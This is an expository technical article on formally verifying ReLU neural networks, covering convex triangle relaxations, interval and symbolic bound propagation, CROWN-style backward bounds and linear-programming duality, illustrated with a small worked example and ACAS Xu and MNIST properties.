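# Verifying ReLU networks with convex relaxations and penalties on relaxation error

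## What a ReLU verifier is asked to prove

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to establish how a trained network behaves on every input in a chosen region. Testing cannot do this, because even a region of two real-valued inputs contains infinitely many points. Tests may expose a fault, but they cannot show that none exists. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) makes this point about an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Earlier certification work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a continuous network could still be faulty at inputs between the tested points.

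Much of the research concerns networks built from the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, the function max(0, z). Verification is difficult because the function's graph is two straight lines joined at a corner. A verifier can replace the graph with a looser set of linear inequalities, called a convex relaxation, which makes the problem easy to compute but allows values the real network never produces. It can also examine the two sides of the corner separately, which is exact but multiplies the number of cases. *PEREGRINN* (Khedr, Ferlez and Shoukry, 2020) combines the two methods and uses a penalty on the relaxation to help decide which neuron to examine next.

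### The network and the question

A feed-forward ReLU network passes its input through a sequence of layers. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and adds a constant, the bias, to get its pre-activation z. It then applies the ReLU function to produce its output, h = max(0, z). The neuron is in its active phase when z ≥ 0, where it outputs z, and in its inactive phase when z ≤ 0, where it outputs 0. The last layer usually omits the ReLU. Training has finished, so the weights are constants and only the input varies.

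*Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, a survey by Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), describes a verification problem using a network f, a set X of inputs and a set Y of outputs. The claim to prove is that f(x) lies in Y for every x in X. A counterexample is an input in X whose output falls outside Y. The claim is true exactly when no counterexample exists, so verifiers usually search for one.

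For this search both sets should be polytopes, meaning sets that a finite list of linear inequalities describes. Khedr and colleagues take an input polytope and an unsafe output polytope, and ask whether the set of inputs that lie in the first and land in the second is empty. If it is, the network is safe. (Their notation can mislead. The output polytope is the unsafe set in their problem statement, but the relaxed program that follows constrains the output to the polytope's complement. Only the first reading fits the rest of the method.)

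The files of the annual verification competition use the same reversal. They describe counterexamples, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) note in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, so "unsat" (unsatisfiable) means that the property holds, and "sat" means that the tool found a violation.

### Two properties as violation searches

Image robustness is the most familiar property. The verifier is given an image that the network classifies correctly and a small number ε, and every pixel may change by at most ε. The input region is then a box, with two inequalities per pixel. Khedr and colleagues used ε = 0.02 and ε = 0.05 on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, so their input polytope has 1,568 inequalities. A violation is any image in the box for which some wrong digit scores at least as high as the right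 one. Each wrong digit has its own polytope of violating outputs, and a union of polytopes is not in general a polytope, so the verifier runs one search for each wrong digit. The network is robust at that image only if none of the nine searches finds a violation.

The other standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers explored neural networks as a replacement for a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, and the resulting 45 networks fit in under 3 megabytes. Each has 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers. The five inputs are the distance to the intruding aircraft, the angle to it, its relative heading and the speeds of both aircraft. The five outputs are scores for five pieces of advice: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to either side. The system chooses the advice with the lowest score.

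One of the ten rules that Katz and colleagues checked covers an intruder directly ahead and flying towards the aircraft. The rule applies when the distance is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet, the angle is within 0.06 radians of straight ahead, the relative heading is at least 3.10 radians (π would be exactly opposite), and the speeds are at least 980 and 960 feet per second. At those speeds the horizontal gap closes in under a second, and the network must not advise "clear of conflict". A violation is an input in this range for which the clear-of-conflict score is no higher than any of the other four scores. These four linear inequalities must all hold together, so they define a single polytope and require only one search per network. Reluplex, the verifier that the paper introduced, proved the rule on all 42 networks to which it applied.

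Another rule in the set requires the network to advise "strong right" when an intruder is near and approaching from the left. The network breaks this rule if any of the four other scores is lower than the score for "strong right", so the violation splits into four polytopes, much as it does for images.

### A network small enough to solve by hand

The following network has two inputs, three hidden neurons and one output:

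f = ReLU(x1 + x2) + 0.1 ReLU(x1 − x2) − ReLU(x1 + 1) + 1

Both inputs range over [−1, 1], so the input polytope is a square. The property to prove is that f never reaches 1.3, so the unsafe output set is defined by the single inequality f ≥ 1.3.

The first step is to ask what each pre-activation can do on the square. For the first two neurons, x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 both range from −2 to 2. These neurons are unstable: the lower bound on z is below 0 and the upper bound above it, so the bounds do not settle the phase. The third is different. Its pre-activation x1 + 1 runs from 0 to 2 and never goes negative, so the neuron is active everywhere on the square and its ReLU can simply go. What remains is

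f = ReLU(x1 + x2) + 0.1 ReLU(x1 − x2) − x1

Each of the two unstable neurons has two possible phases, active and inactive. An active neuron satisfies h = z and z ≥ 0, and an inactive one satisfies h = 0 and z ≤ 0. These constraints are all linear, so once we fix both neurons' phases, f is a linear function on a piece of the square.

| Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Piece of the square | f on that piece | Largest value |
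|---|---|---|---|---|
| active | active | x1 + x2 ≥ 0, x1 − x2 ≥ 0 | 0.1 x1 + 0.9 x2 | 1.0, at (1, 1) |
| active | inactive | x1 + x2 ≥ 0, x1 − x2 ≤ 0 | x2 | 1.0, along the edge x2 = 1 |
| inactive | active | x1 + x2 ≤ 0, x1 − x2 ≥ 0 | −0.9 x1 − 0.1 x2 | 1.0, at (−1, −1) |
| inactive | inactive | x1 + x2 ≤ 0, x1 − x2 ≤ 0 | −x1 | 1.0, along the edge x1 = −1 |

The true maximum is 1.0, so the property holds with 0.3 to spare.

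This procedure applies to networks of any size. Once every neuron has a phase, a network of any depth reduces to one affine map (a linear function plus a constant), as Swisa and Katz (2025) explain in *Learning to Split*. Checking whether that map sends some point of its piece into the unsafe polytope is then a linear program, which standard solvers handle in polynomial time. Fixing an unstable neuron to one phase and examining both possibilities is called conditioning, though many papers call it splitting or branching.

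### How many cases there are

Two unstable neurons gave four cases, and N unstable neurons give up to 2^N. If all 300 ReLUs in an ACAS Xu network were unstable, there could be about 2 × 10^90 cases.

The number of phase combinations that actually occur can be far below 2^100, because many may occur at no input. In a network with one hidden layer, each neuron splits the input space along a single straight boundary. With two inputs, 100 neurons give 100 lines, which cut the plane into at most 5,051 pieces. *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* uses this fact in an algorithm that visits the pieces and solves linear programs on each. For a fixed number of inputs, its running time grows only polynomially with the number of neurons. But the running time grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so the algorithm is of little help for a 784-pixel image.

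Depth also makes verification harder. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) state in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that a network with d inputs, ℓ layers and at most n neurons in each hidden layer has at most on the order of n^((ℓ−1)d) linear pieces. They also proved that simply enumerating the pieces is essentially the best possible method in the worst case if the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used conjecture about the minimum time needed to solve certain logic problems, holds.

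The classic result on difficulty is older. Katz and colleagues stated in 2017 that deciding whether a violation exists is NP-complete. This means that a proposed violation is quick to check, and that a fast method for finding violations in every ReLU network would also be a fast method for every other problem in the large class NP, which most computer scientists think impossible. Their proof translates 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for a set of variables so that a list of clauses all hold, where each clause offers three alternatives. One ReLU handles one clause. If q1, q2 and q3 are the three alternatives, each equal to 0 or 1, then

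y = 1 − ReLU(1 − q1 − q2 − q3)

equals 1 when at least one alternative is true and 0 when none is. Add up y over n clauses, and the total can reach n only if some assignment satisfies them all. Asking whether the network can output n is therefore the same as solving the logic problem.

The theorem is correct, but the original proof had gaps in both halves, which *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) repaired. To show that violations can be checked quickly, Katz and colleagues proposed guessing the violating input and running the network on it, but they did not show that a suitable input can be written in a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead guess the phase of every neuron. This leaves one linear program, and standard theory bounds the size of its solution.

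The other gap in the proof was that it failed to exclude inputs such as x = 0.5. The translation needs each input to be close to 0 or 1, and the proof tried to enforce this by requiring ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) to lie between 0 and ε. But at x = 0.5 both terms are 0, which the requirement allows. Requiring the sum to equal ε would fix this, since for small ε only x = 0 and x = 1 satisfy it.

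Sälzer and Lange showed that verification is hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) shows that it remains hard when the property only compares that output with a threshold, as in the running example. The theorem there is about proving safety. An unsafe verdict has short evidence, a violating input that anyone can run through the network, but a safe verdict has no comparably short certificate in general unless a second standard conjecture, that NP and coNP differ, is false.

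*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows that exact verification can remain hard after random noise is added to every weight and bias. Under a standard assumption, no exact verifier runs in polynomial time on average over the noise for every starting network. The hardness therefore does not depend on weights that line up too exactly to occur in practice. However, an adversary may still choose the starting network, and Soltanalian does not claim that typical trained networks are hard.

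Experience suggests that many verification problems are tractable, at least at modest size. Reluplex needed 52,080 case splits to check the head-on rule for ACAS Xu on 42 networks, an average of 1,240 per network. Other rules were harder to check, and Reluplex timed out on one that covered a much larger input region.

### Sound, complete, or both

A verifier can return safe, unsafe or unknown. It is sound if it never labels an unsafe network safe. It is complete if, given enough time, it always returns safe or unsafe; Liu and colleagues add that an unsafe verdict must be true. Both are properties of the algorithm in exact arithmetic. Some of the original ACAS Xu runs took days and some never finished, whereas the 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds per instance, so even a complete verifier can run out of time without proving anything.

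Relaxation alone is sound but incomplete. The relaxed network allows every behavior of the real network, plus some that the real network cannot produce, so if the relaxed network never enters the unsafe polytope, neither does the real one. If the relaxed network does enter it, the point that the solver returns may be a spurious counterexample, which violates the property in the relaxed network but not in the real one. In the running example, the true maximum of f is 1.0, but a relaxation that lets f exceed 1.3 leaves the property unproved, so the verifier should return "unknown".

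A verifier can close the gap between the relaxed problem and the real one by conditioning, which means choosing an unstable neuron and solving two problems, one with the neuron active and one with it inactive. Every real input belongs to at least one of them, so if both are safe, the original problem is safe. Fixing a neuron's phase also removes its relaxation. In the worst case, the procedure continues until every neuron has a fixed phase. The relaxed problem is then the same as the real one, and a linear program solves it exactly. Katz and colleagues proved Reluplex complete by essentially this argument. PEREGRiNN is sound and complete for the same reason, since its search stops only when it has found a real counterexample or accounted for every combination of phases.

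A verifier can rule out many phase combinations at once. If it fixes the phases of k of the N unstable neurons and the relaxed problem already has no solution, then it has ruled out all 2^(N−k) combinations that share those fixed phases. How soon this happens depends on how tightly the inequalities bound each ReLU and on which neurons the verifier fixes first.

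## Replacing each ReLU with linear inequalities

How closely linear inequalities can approximate a ReLU depends on the range of its pre-activation z. If z is never negative, the neuron needs no relaxation. A verifier therefore starts by computing, for each neuron, a lower bound l and an upper bound u on z that hold for every input in the region.

### Bounds from interval arithmetic

The simplest way to get these bounds is interval arithmetic, which computes ranges one layer at a time. A weighted sum plus a bias is largest when every input with a positive weight is at its upper bound and every input with a negative weight is at its lower bound. Swapping the bounds gives the smallest value. Since max(0, z) never decreases as z grows, the neuron's output lies between max(0, l) and max(0, u), and this range is used to compute the bounds for the next layer.

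*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) gives an equivalent form that is easier to use by hand, describing each range by its centre μ and radius r. A layer with weights W and bias b turns μ into Wμ + b and r into |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute value of each entry of W. In the running example, both inputs have centre 0 and radius 1, so x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 both have centre 0 and radius 2, while x1 + 1 has centre 1 and radius 1. These match the ranges already found, [−2, 2] for the first two neurons and [0, 2] for the third.

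The bounds sort the neurons into inactive (u ≤ 0), where the verifier can write h = 0, active (l ≥ 0), where it can write h = z, and unstable. In *TorchLean* (2026), which formalises neural networks in the proof-checking language Lean, neurons with a settled phase pass linear bounds on without loss, and only unstable neurons add a gap. (Definitions differ slightly at the edge. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026) counts a neuron as active only if l is strictly above 0, which would leave the third neuron of the example unstable. With l = 0, though, the relaxation described below collapses to the line h = z, so the bounds come out the same.)

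Over a box of inputs, interval arithmetic is exact for the first layer, because each input can reach its extreme independently of the others. In later layers it overestimates the neurons' ranges, because the formulas ignore the fact that the neurons of a layer cannot all reach their extremes at the same input, as Khedr (2021) explains in *Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, a master's thesis on PEREGRiNN.

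The output of the running example shows how much this can cost. All three hidden neurons have outputs between 0 and 2, and f = h1 + 0.1 h2 − h3 + 1, so interval arithmetic gives

f ≤ 2 + 0.2 − 0 + 1 = 3.2.

But h1 reaches 2 only at (1, 1), h2 reaches 2 only at (1, −1), and h3 reaches 0 only where x1 = −1, so no input achieves two of these at once. The true maximum of f is 1.0, but the bound of 3.2 is too loose to prove that f stays below 1.3. In a deeper network, the next layer would take these inflated ranges as input and widen them further. Szász and Bánhelyi (2024) conclude in *Effective inclusion methods for verification of ReLU neural networks* that overestimation severely limits the usefulness of interval arithmetic.

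### The triangle relaxation

Interval arithmetic discards the link between a neuron's input and its output. It records that z lies in [l, u] and h in [0, u], and allows every combination of the two. Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, the paper that introduced the solver Planet, kept part of the link by using three inequalities for each unstable neuron:

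- h ≥ 0
- h ≥ z
- h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The two lower inequalities place h on or above both straight pieces of the ReLU. The upper inequality places h on or below the line joining the ends of the graph, (l, 0) and (u, u), which has slope u/(u − l). The ReLU is convex, so its graph lies on or below this line between those points.

The three inequalities enclose a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). Gokavarapu (2025) proves in *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks* that this triangle is the convex hull of the graph, the smallest convex set that contains it, so no convex constraint on z and h could remove more false points without also removing real ones. The relaxation is still standard. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026), for example, uses the same upper line.

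Earlier relaxations were looser. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, 2017) compares Planet's triangle with the relaxation in Reluplex, which has the same two lower inequalities but caps h at the constant u. With input bounds of −2 and 2, the box from interval arithmetic has area 8, the Reluplex region has area 6 and the triangle has area 2.

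The three inequalities also force z to lie between l and u, so these bounds must be valid. If a verifier wrongly used u = 1 for the first neuron of the example, the relaxation would exclude the input (1, 1), where z = 2, and the verifier could miss a violation there.

### How loose the triangle is

The relaxation error of a neuron is h − max(0, z), the height of the relaxed output above the true one. For a given z it can be at most the distance from the ReLU up to the sloping line. To the left of zero this distance is u(z − l)/(u − l), which grows as z approaches 0. To the right it is −l(u − z)/(u − l), which shrinks as z moves away. The largest possible error is therefore at the corner, z = 0, where it equals

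−lu/(u − l).

The triangle has a base of length −l along the horizontal axis and a height of u, so its area is −lu/2. The base length and the area are positive because l is negative.

| Bounds on z | Largest error | Area |
|---|---|---|
| [−2, 2] | 1 | 2 |
| [−1, 1] | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| [−0.1, 2] | 0.095 | 0.1 |
| [−0.1, 100] | 0.0999 | 5 |

Halving both bounds halves the largest error and divides the area by four. Moving one bound towards 0 also reduces both measures, and the largest error never exceeds the smaller of −l and u. The two measures can rank triangles differently. The long, thin triangle in the last row has a larger area than the first one, but its largest error is a tenth as large.

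If tighter bounds bring l up to 0 or u down to 0, the triangle collapses to a line and the error disappears. Each neuron that becomes stable in this way also shortens the search, because it halves the worst-case number of phase combinations, as *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) points out. Verifiers have much stronger methods than interval arithmetic for tightening these bounds.

### One linear program for the whole network

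Once every neuron has its bounds, the verifier can collect everything it knows into one set of linear constraints. The variables are the inputs and, for each neuron, z and h. The constraints are:

- the inequalities of the input polytope
- one equation per neuron, setting z to the weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs plus the bias
- h = 0 for each inactive neuron, h = z for each active one, and the three triangle inequalities for each unstable one
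- the inequalities of the unsafe output polytope

These constraints are all linear, so a linear programming solver can decide whether any assignment satisfies them. The program also stays small. The smallest MNIST network that Khedr and colleagues tested has 512 ReLUs, which need at most 1,536 triangle inequalities but could have up to 2^512 phase combinations.

In the running example we can substitute for z and leave out the third neuron, which is active everywhere. With l = −2 and u = 2, the upper inequality becomes h ≤ z/2 + 1, and the full program is

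−1 ≤ x1 ≤ 1, −1 ≤ x2 ≤ 1

h1 ≥ 0, h1 ≥ x1 + x2, h1 ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + 1

h2 ≥ 0, h2 ≥ x1 − x2, h2 ≤ (x1 − x2)/2 + 1

h1 + 0.1 h2 − x1 ≥ 1.3

A verifier can use the solver to search for any point that satisfies these constraints, or it can drop the last line, maximise f = h1 + 0.1 h2 − x1 and compare the maximum with 1.3. Both methods determine whether the proof succeeds, but the maximum also shows by how much it succeeds or fails.

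Here the maximum is easy to find by hand. Both h1 and h2 have positive weights in f, so each should sit on its upper line. Substituting the two lines gives

f ≤ 1.1 − 0.45 x1 + 0.45 x2,

which is largest at x = (−1, 1), where it equals 2.0. The triangle has removed more than half of the excess in the interval bound of 3.2, but 2.0 is still above 1.3 and the property remains unproved. (The Reluplex relaxation does no better than intervals here. It allows h1 = h2 = 2 at x1 = −1, which gives 3.2 again.)

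At (−1, 1) the first neuron has z = 0 and h = 1. Its true output is 0, so its relaxation error is 1, the largest its triangle allows. The second neuron has z = −2 and h = 0, which equals its true output because z is at its lower bound, where the triangle narrows to a point. The real network outputs 1.0 at this input, and the extra 1.0 in the relaxed value comes entirely from the first neuron.

The triangle has been proved to be the tightest convex relaxation of a single ReLU, but *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) stresses that it is not optimal for the network as a whole. For the whole example network, the convex hull of the points (x1, x2, f) would have a maximum f of exactly 1.0, because taking a convex hull never raises the maximum of a linear function. The difference between 1.0 and 2.0 comes from relaxing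 each neuron separately, and relaxations that treat several neurons together can reduce it.

Even so, the triangle contributed to large speedups when it was introduced. Ehlers built 500 verification problems from a small network that predicts whether two vehicles on curved paths will collide. Two general-purpose solvers, Yices and Gurobi, were too slow on these problems to be practical. Both became much faster when Ehlers added Planet's linear constraints to their input, and Gurobi was then slightly faster than Planet itself on most of the problems. Those constraints included bounds that Planet had already tightened, so the triangle accounts for only part of the speedup.

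### What the solver's answer proves

If the solver reports that the program is infeasible, meaning that no assignment satisfies all the constraints, the network is safe. This is because running the network on a violating input would produce values of z and h that satisfy every constraint.

An infeasible linear program also has a short proof of infeasibility. In the running example, raising the threshold from 1.3 to 2.1, which is above the relaxed maximum, makes the program infeasible. The proof adds f ≥ 2.1, the upper inequality for h1, the upper inequality for h2 multiplied by 0.1, and the limits x1 ≥ −1 and x2 ≤ 1 multiplied by 0.45 each. Every variable cancels, leaving 0 ≤ −0.1, which is impossible. Gokavarapu proposes that verifiers export these multipliers so that a separate checker can check them in exact arithmetic without trusting the solver.

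A feasible program does not prove a violation, so the verifier runs the input part of the solution through the real network to check. In the running example, that input is (−1, 1), where f is 1.0, so the counterexample is spurious. A real violation could still lie elsewhere in the square, so the verdict at this stage is "unknown".

If every relaxation error in the solution is zero, the recorded values match what the network computes and the violation is real. A violation can also be real when some errors are nonzero. For example, if the property were that f never reaches 0.9, maximising f would return the same point, (−1, 1), with the same error of 1 on the first neuron, but the network's real output of 1.0 would violate the property. The search procedure in Khedr's thesis returns "unsafe" from the linear program only when no neuron is relaxed, so here it would condition a neuron and continue.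 Running the input through the network takes little computation and would end the search immediately.

### The program printed in the PEREGRiNN paper

The program that Khedr and colleagues give for PEREGRiNN contains only the two lower inequalities, h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z. The same pair appears in the paper's first version, *Effective Formal Verification of Neural Networks using the Geometry of Linear Regions* (2020), which describes each variable as lying above the neuron's response. They may have omitted the upper inequality only from the notation, since they call their encoding "the usual linear constraints" and Khedr's thesis sets out the full triangle in its background chapter before repeating the shorter program.

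The program as printed is much weaker because it omits the upper line. The triangle becomes an infinite wedge, so h can be arbitrarily large for any z. In the running example, x = (0, 0), h1 = 1.3 and h2 = 0 satisfy every constraint and give f = 1.3. Raising h1 to 1,000,000 gives f = 1,000,000. The program is therefore feasible for every threshold and cannot prove an upper bound on f while either neuron is unfixed. Fixing only the first neuron's phase would not help, because h2 could still be arbitrarily large. The verifier would have to check all four combinations of phases, as in the hand calculation.

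The upper inequality matters only where a larger h moves the output towards the unsafe set. For example, the third neuron has weight −1 in f. On a wider square it would be unstable, but raising its output would only lower f, so its two lower inequalities would be enough to find the maximum. In deeper networks a neuron usually feeds later neurons through both positive and negative weights, so the upper inequality is generally needed.

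Dropping the upper bound on a ReLU's output leaves the method sound and complete, since the wedge still contains every real behaviour of the neuron and fixing the neuron's phase still removes the relaxation. But the linear program rules out fewer combinations of phases before the search has fixed most of the neurons. PEREGRiNN can recover some of the lost pruning through symbolic interval analysis, a separate step that computes its own bounds and can settle phases without the linear program. Its penalty on slack cannot recover any, because an objective affects which feasible point the solver returns but cannot make a feasible program infeasible.

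## Computing bounds by linear programming or by propagation

The size of each triangle depends on the bounds l and u, which interval arithmetic makes too wide from the second layer onwards. A verifier can tighten them by giving the relaxed network to a general linear programming solver, which finds the exact optimum of the relaxation, or by passing linear inequalities from layer to layer with little more than matrix multiplication. The second method, bound propagation, is much faster but often looser. The same choice arises at the output, where the verifier has to bound f.

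### Two linear programs for every neuron

The linear program in the previous section maximised f, but a linear program can also bound the pre-activation of a hidden neuron. For each neuron, the verifier minimises the pre-activation over the relaxation of all earlier layers to get l, maximises it to get u, and builds the neuron's triangle from these bounds. Neurons in the same layer do not depend on one another, so their programs can run in parallel, but the layers must be processed in order.

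This requires solving up to 1,024 linear programs for the 512-ReLU MNIST network before the verifier checks anything about the output. In 2019, Salman and colleagues solved these programs for every neuron in a range of image classifiers. The experiments took more than 22 CPU-years on a cluster of 1,000 CPU nodes.

Solving the linear programs exactly improved the bounds. For one MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, a fast propagation method failed to certify 71.34% of the test images at ε = 0.1, and the exact programs reduced this to 61.59%. But solving them is much less practical during a search, because fixing one neuron's phase can change the bounds of every neuron after it. Keeping the bounds exact throughout would require solving the programs again for each subproblem.

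### Symbolic intervals

Symbolic interval analysis, which Shiqi Wang and colleagues developed in the 2018 tools ReluVal and Neurify, stores a lower and an upper bound on each neuron's value as linear functions of the network's inputs. For a weighted sum, the verifier combines these functions by the same rule of signs as in interval arithmetic. It computes a number from a function only when it needs l or u, by setting each input to the end of its range that minimizes the lower function or maximizes the upper one.

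The difficulty comes at an unstable ReLU, because applying max(0, z) to a linear function gives a function that is no longer linear. ReluVal fell back on constants there. The later version, which Khedr sets out in the thesis on PEREGRiNN, uses two parallel lines instead. The upper function goes through the triangle's sloping top edge, and the lower function goes through a line of the same slope that passes through the origin:

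uz/(u − l) ≤ h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

In the running example, this puts h1 between 0.5(x1 + x2) and 0.5(x1 + x2) + 1, and h2 between 0.5(x1 − x2) and 0.5(x1 − x2) + 1. The third neuron is active, so h3 = x1 + 1 exactly. Adding these up with the output weights gives

−0.45 x1 + 0.45 x2 ≤ f ≤ 1.1 − 0.45 x1 + 0.45 x2

and therefore −0.9 ≤ f ≤ 2.0 on the square. The upper bound is the same as the linear program's, and no solver was needed. With ReluVal's constants, f ≤ 2.2 − x1, which is no better than the interval bound of 3.2.

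PEREGRiNN also uses the symbolic bounds to tighten the linear program's constraints. According to Khedr, the search fixes neurons close to the input first because PEREGRiNN uses this symbolic analysis.

Working forwards can give loose bounds, though, because the analysis has to choose the lines for h1 before it reaches the layers that use h1. Suppose a second layer had two neurons that both computed h1 + 1, and the output subtracted one from the other. The true output would always be 0, but the analysis would use the upper line of h1 for one neuron and the lower line for the other, so it would show only that the output is at most 1.

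### Propagating backwards from the output

CROWN, which Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, introduced, avoids this problem by starting at the output. DeepPoly, published soon afterwards, propagates bounds backwards in the same way. To find an upper bound on f, the verifier takes these steps:

1. Write f as a weighted sum of the outputs h of the last hidden layer, plus a constant.
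2. Replace each unstable h by a single line. If its coefficient is positive, use the upper line, u(z − l)/(u − l). If its coefficient is negative, use a lower line αz, where the slope α is any number from 0 to 1. Stable neurons need no approximation.
3. Replace each z by its weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, and collect the terms.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until only the inputs remain, then set each input to the end of its range that makes the expression largest.

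A lower bound on f needs the same steps with the two kinds of line swapped and the final expression minimised.

The running example has one hidden layer, so one pass is enough. The output is f = h1 + 0.1 h2 − h3 + 1. The coefficients of h1 and h2 are positive, so both neurons get their upper lines, z/2 + 1. The coefficient of h3 is negative, but that neuron is active and h3 = z3. This gives

f ≤ (z1/2 + 1) + 0.1 (z2/2 + 1) − z3 + 1 = 0.5 z1 + 0.05 z2 − z3 + 2.1.

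Substituting z1 = x1 + x2, z2 = x1 − x2 and z3 = x1 + 1 gives

f ≤ 1.1 − 0.45 x1 + 0.45 x2.

The coefficient of x1 is negative and that of x2 is positive, so the bound is largest at (−1, 1), where it equals 2.0. The linear program returned the same point. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) uses the corner found this way as a candidate counterexample because finding it takes almost no computation.

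With only one hidden layer, the forward and backward methods give the same upper bound. They differ on the network with two copies of h1 + 1. The backward method collects the terms in h1 before choosing a line, which gives a coefficient of 1 − 1 = 0 and the correct result that the output is at most 0.

The same procedure also gives the bounds on the hidden neurons. The verifier treats each z as the output and propagates back from there, one layer at a time. For m layers of n neurons, this takes on the order of m²n³ operations, because each layer needs its own pass through all the layers before it.

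The procedure does not specify which lower line to use. Neurify and a similar method, Fast-Lin, give it the same slope as the upper line. Zhang and colleagues instead choose the slope α that minimizes the area between the line and the ReLU. That area is αl²/2 + (1 − α)u²/2, which is linear in α, so the best α is 1 if u ≥ −l and 0 otherwise. On an MNIST network with four layers of 1,024 neurons, this rule certified an ε that was 21% larger on average than Fast-Lin's. It took 3.57 seconds per image on one CPU thread, compared with 1.53 seconds for Fast-Lin. Both times are from 2018 and include the search for the largest ε that each method could certify.

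The relaxation with the smallest area does not always give the best bound. In the running example, the rule sets a slope of 1 for both unstable neurons, which gives f ≥ 0.1 x1 + 0.9 x2 and so a lower bound of −1.0. Neurify's parallel lines gave −0.9, which is closer to the true minimum of −0.8 at (1, −1).

### Why every slope gives a valid bound

The lower bound h ≥ αz is a weighted average of the inequalities h ≥ z and h ≥ 0, which define two edges of the triangle, with weights α and 1 − α. The real neuron satisfies both inequalities, so it also satisfies their average for any α between 0 and 1. A poor choice of slope therefore loosens the bound without making it invalid.

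Every linear program has a dual, a second program whose variables are the multipliers on the first program's constraints. Any admissible set of multipliers gives a bound on the original program's optimum, and the best set gives the optimum exactly. The infeasibility proof in the previous section used multipliers of 1 and 0.1 on the upper inequalities for h1 and h2, and 0.45 on each of the two input limits. The same numbers appear in the backward pass above, as the coefficients of h1 and h2 and then of the inputs. Backward propagation therefore produces an admissible dual solution without solving the linear program.

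Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, derived this result from the dual of the triangle program. They showed that the dual has the form of a backward pass through the network, almost identical to the one that computes gradients in training, with one free slope for each unstable neuron. They set each slope to u/(u − l) rather than searching for the best value, so a single backward pass gave a bound and required little enough computation to use during training. One of the networks they trained provably had a test error below 5.8% on MNIST at ε = 0.1.

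*A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks* (Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues, 2018) uses a different dual. It drops the equations that connect the layers and, for each one, adds to the objective a multiplier times the amount by which the equation is violated. These terms are zero for any real run of the network, so the maximum of the relaxed problem is at least the true maximum, whatever the multipliers. The relaxed problem is easy to solve because it splits into separate problems for each layer, most of them in a single variable. Finding the best multipliers is a convex problem, and the verifier can stop at any time and still have a valid bound. The corresponding search over Wong and Kolter's slopes is not convex, so it may not find the best ones.

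For ReLU networks, Dvijotham and colleagues proved that their dual is equivalent to the dual of Ehlers's linear program. Salman and colleagues then brought these methods into one framework, in which Fast-Lin, CROWN and Wong and Kolter's method differ only in their choice of slopes. They also proved that the best dual bound equals the optimum of the linear program. So if two verifiers use the same l and u for the hidden neurons, the one that propagates can match the one that solves the linear program, but it cannot beat it. (*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) goes beyond this limit by tightening the relaxation itself.)

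### Tuning the slopes

Since any slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, a verifier can search for slopes that give a better one. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) does this with the tools used to train neural networks, in a method now known as α-CROWN. The method computes how the bound changes with each slope, moves all the slopes a small step in the direction that improves the bound, and resets any slope that has left the allowed range. (The paper's printed formula minimises the lower bound over the slopes, which must be a slip, since the aim is to raise it.) The verifier takes 100 steps on the original problem and 10 on each later subproblem, stopping early if it proves the property.

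The lower bound in the running example shows how this works. With slopes α1 and α2 for the two unstable neurons,

f ≥ (α1 + 0.1 α2 − 1) x1 + (α1 − 0.1 α2) x2,

and the smallest value of the right-hand side on the square is

−|α1 + 0.1 α2 − 1| − |α1 − 0.1 α2|.

Gradient ascent starts from the values CROWN's rule gives, α1 = α2 = 1, where the bound is −1.0. The derivative there is −2 with respect to α1 and 0 with respect to α2, so lowering α1 raises the bound. A step of size 0.25 moves α1 to 0.5 and leaves α2 unchanged. The bound is now −0.4 − 0.4 = −0.8, which is the true minimum, so no further step can improve it.

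However, tuning does not improve the upper bound. Both unstable neurons have positive coefficients in that bound, so both use the upper line, whose slope is fixed. The bound stays at 2.0, the same as the linear program's, and the property f < 1.3 remains unproved.

### Improving the hidden neurons' bounds as well

The comparison with linear programming assumed that both methods used the same bounds l and u for the hidden neurons. α-CROWN can also tighten these bounds, because it computes them by propagation with their own slopes. Better slopes in the early layers give smaller triangles in the later ones.

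Suppose we add a fourth neuron to the running example, in a second hidden layer, with pre-activation z4 = f + 0.8. Since f is never below −0.8, this neuron is active everywhere on the square. But CROWN's untuned slopes only give f ≥ −1.0, which puts z4 between −0.2 and 2.8, so the neuron looks unstable and a linear program built on those bounds has to relax it. If we maximize h4 − z4, the program uses the line h4 ≤ (2.8/3)(z4 + 0.2) and gets 0.187, at a point where z4 = 0. The true maximum is 0. Tuned slopes raise the lower bound on z4 to 0, so the neuron no longer needs the triangle relaxation and propagation gets the correct maximum.

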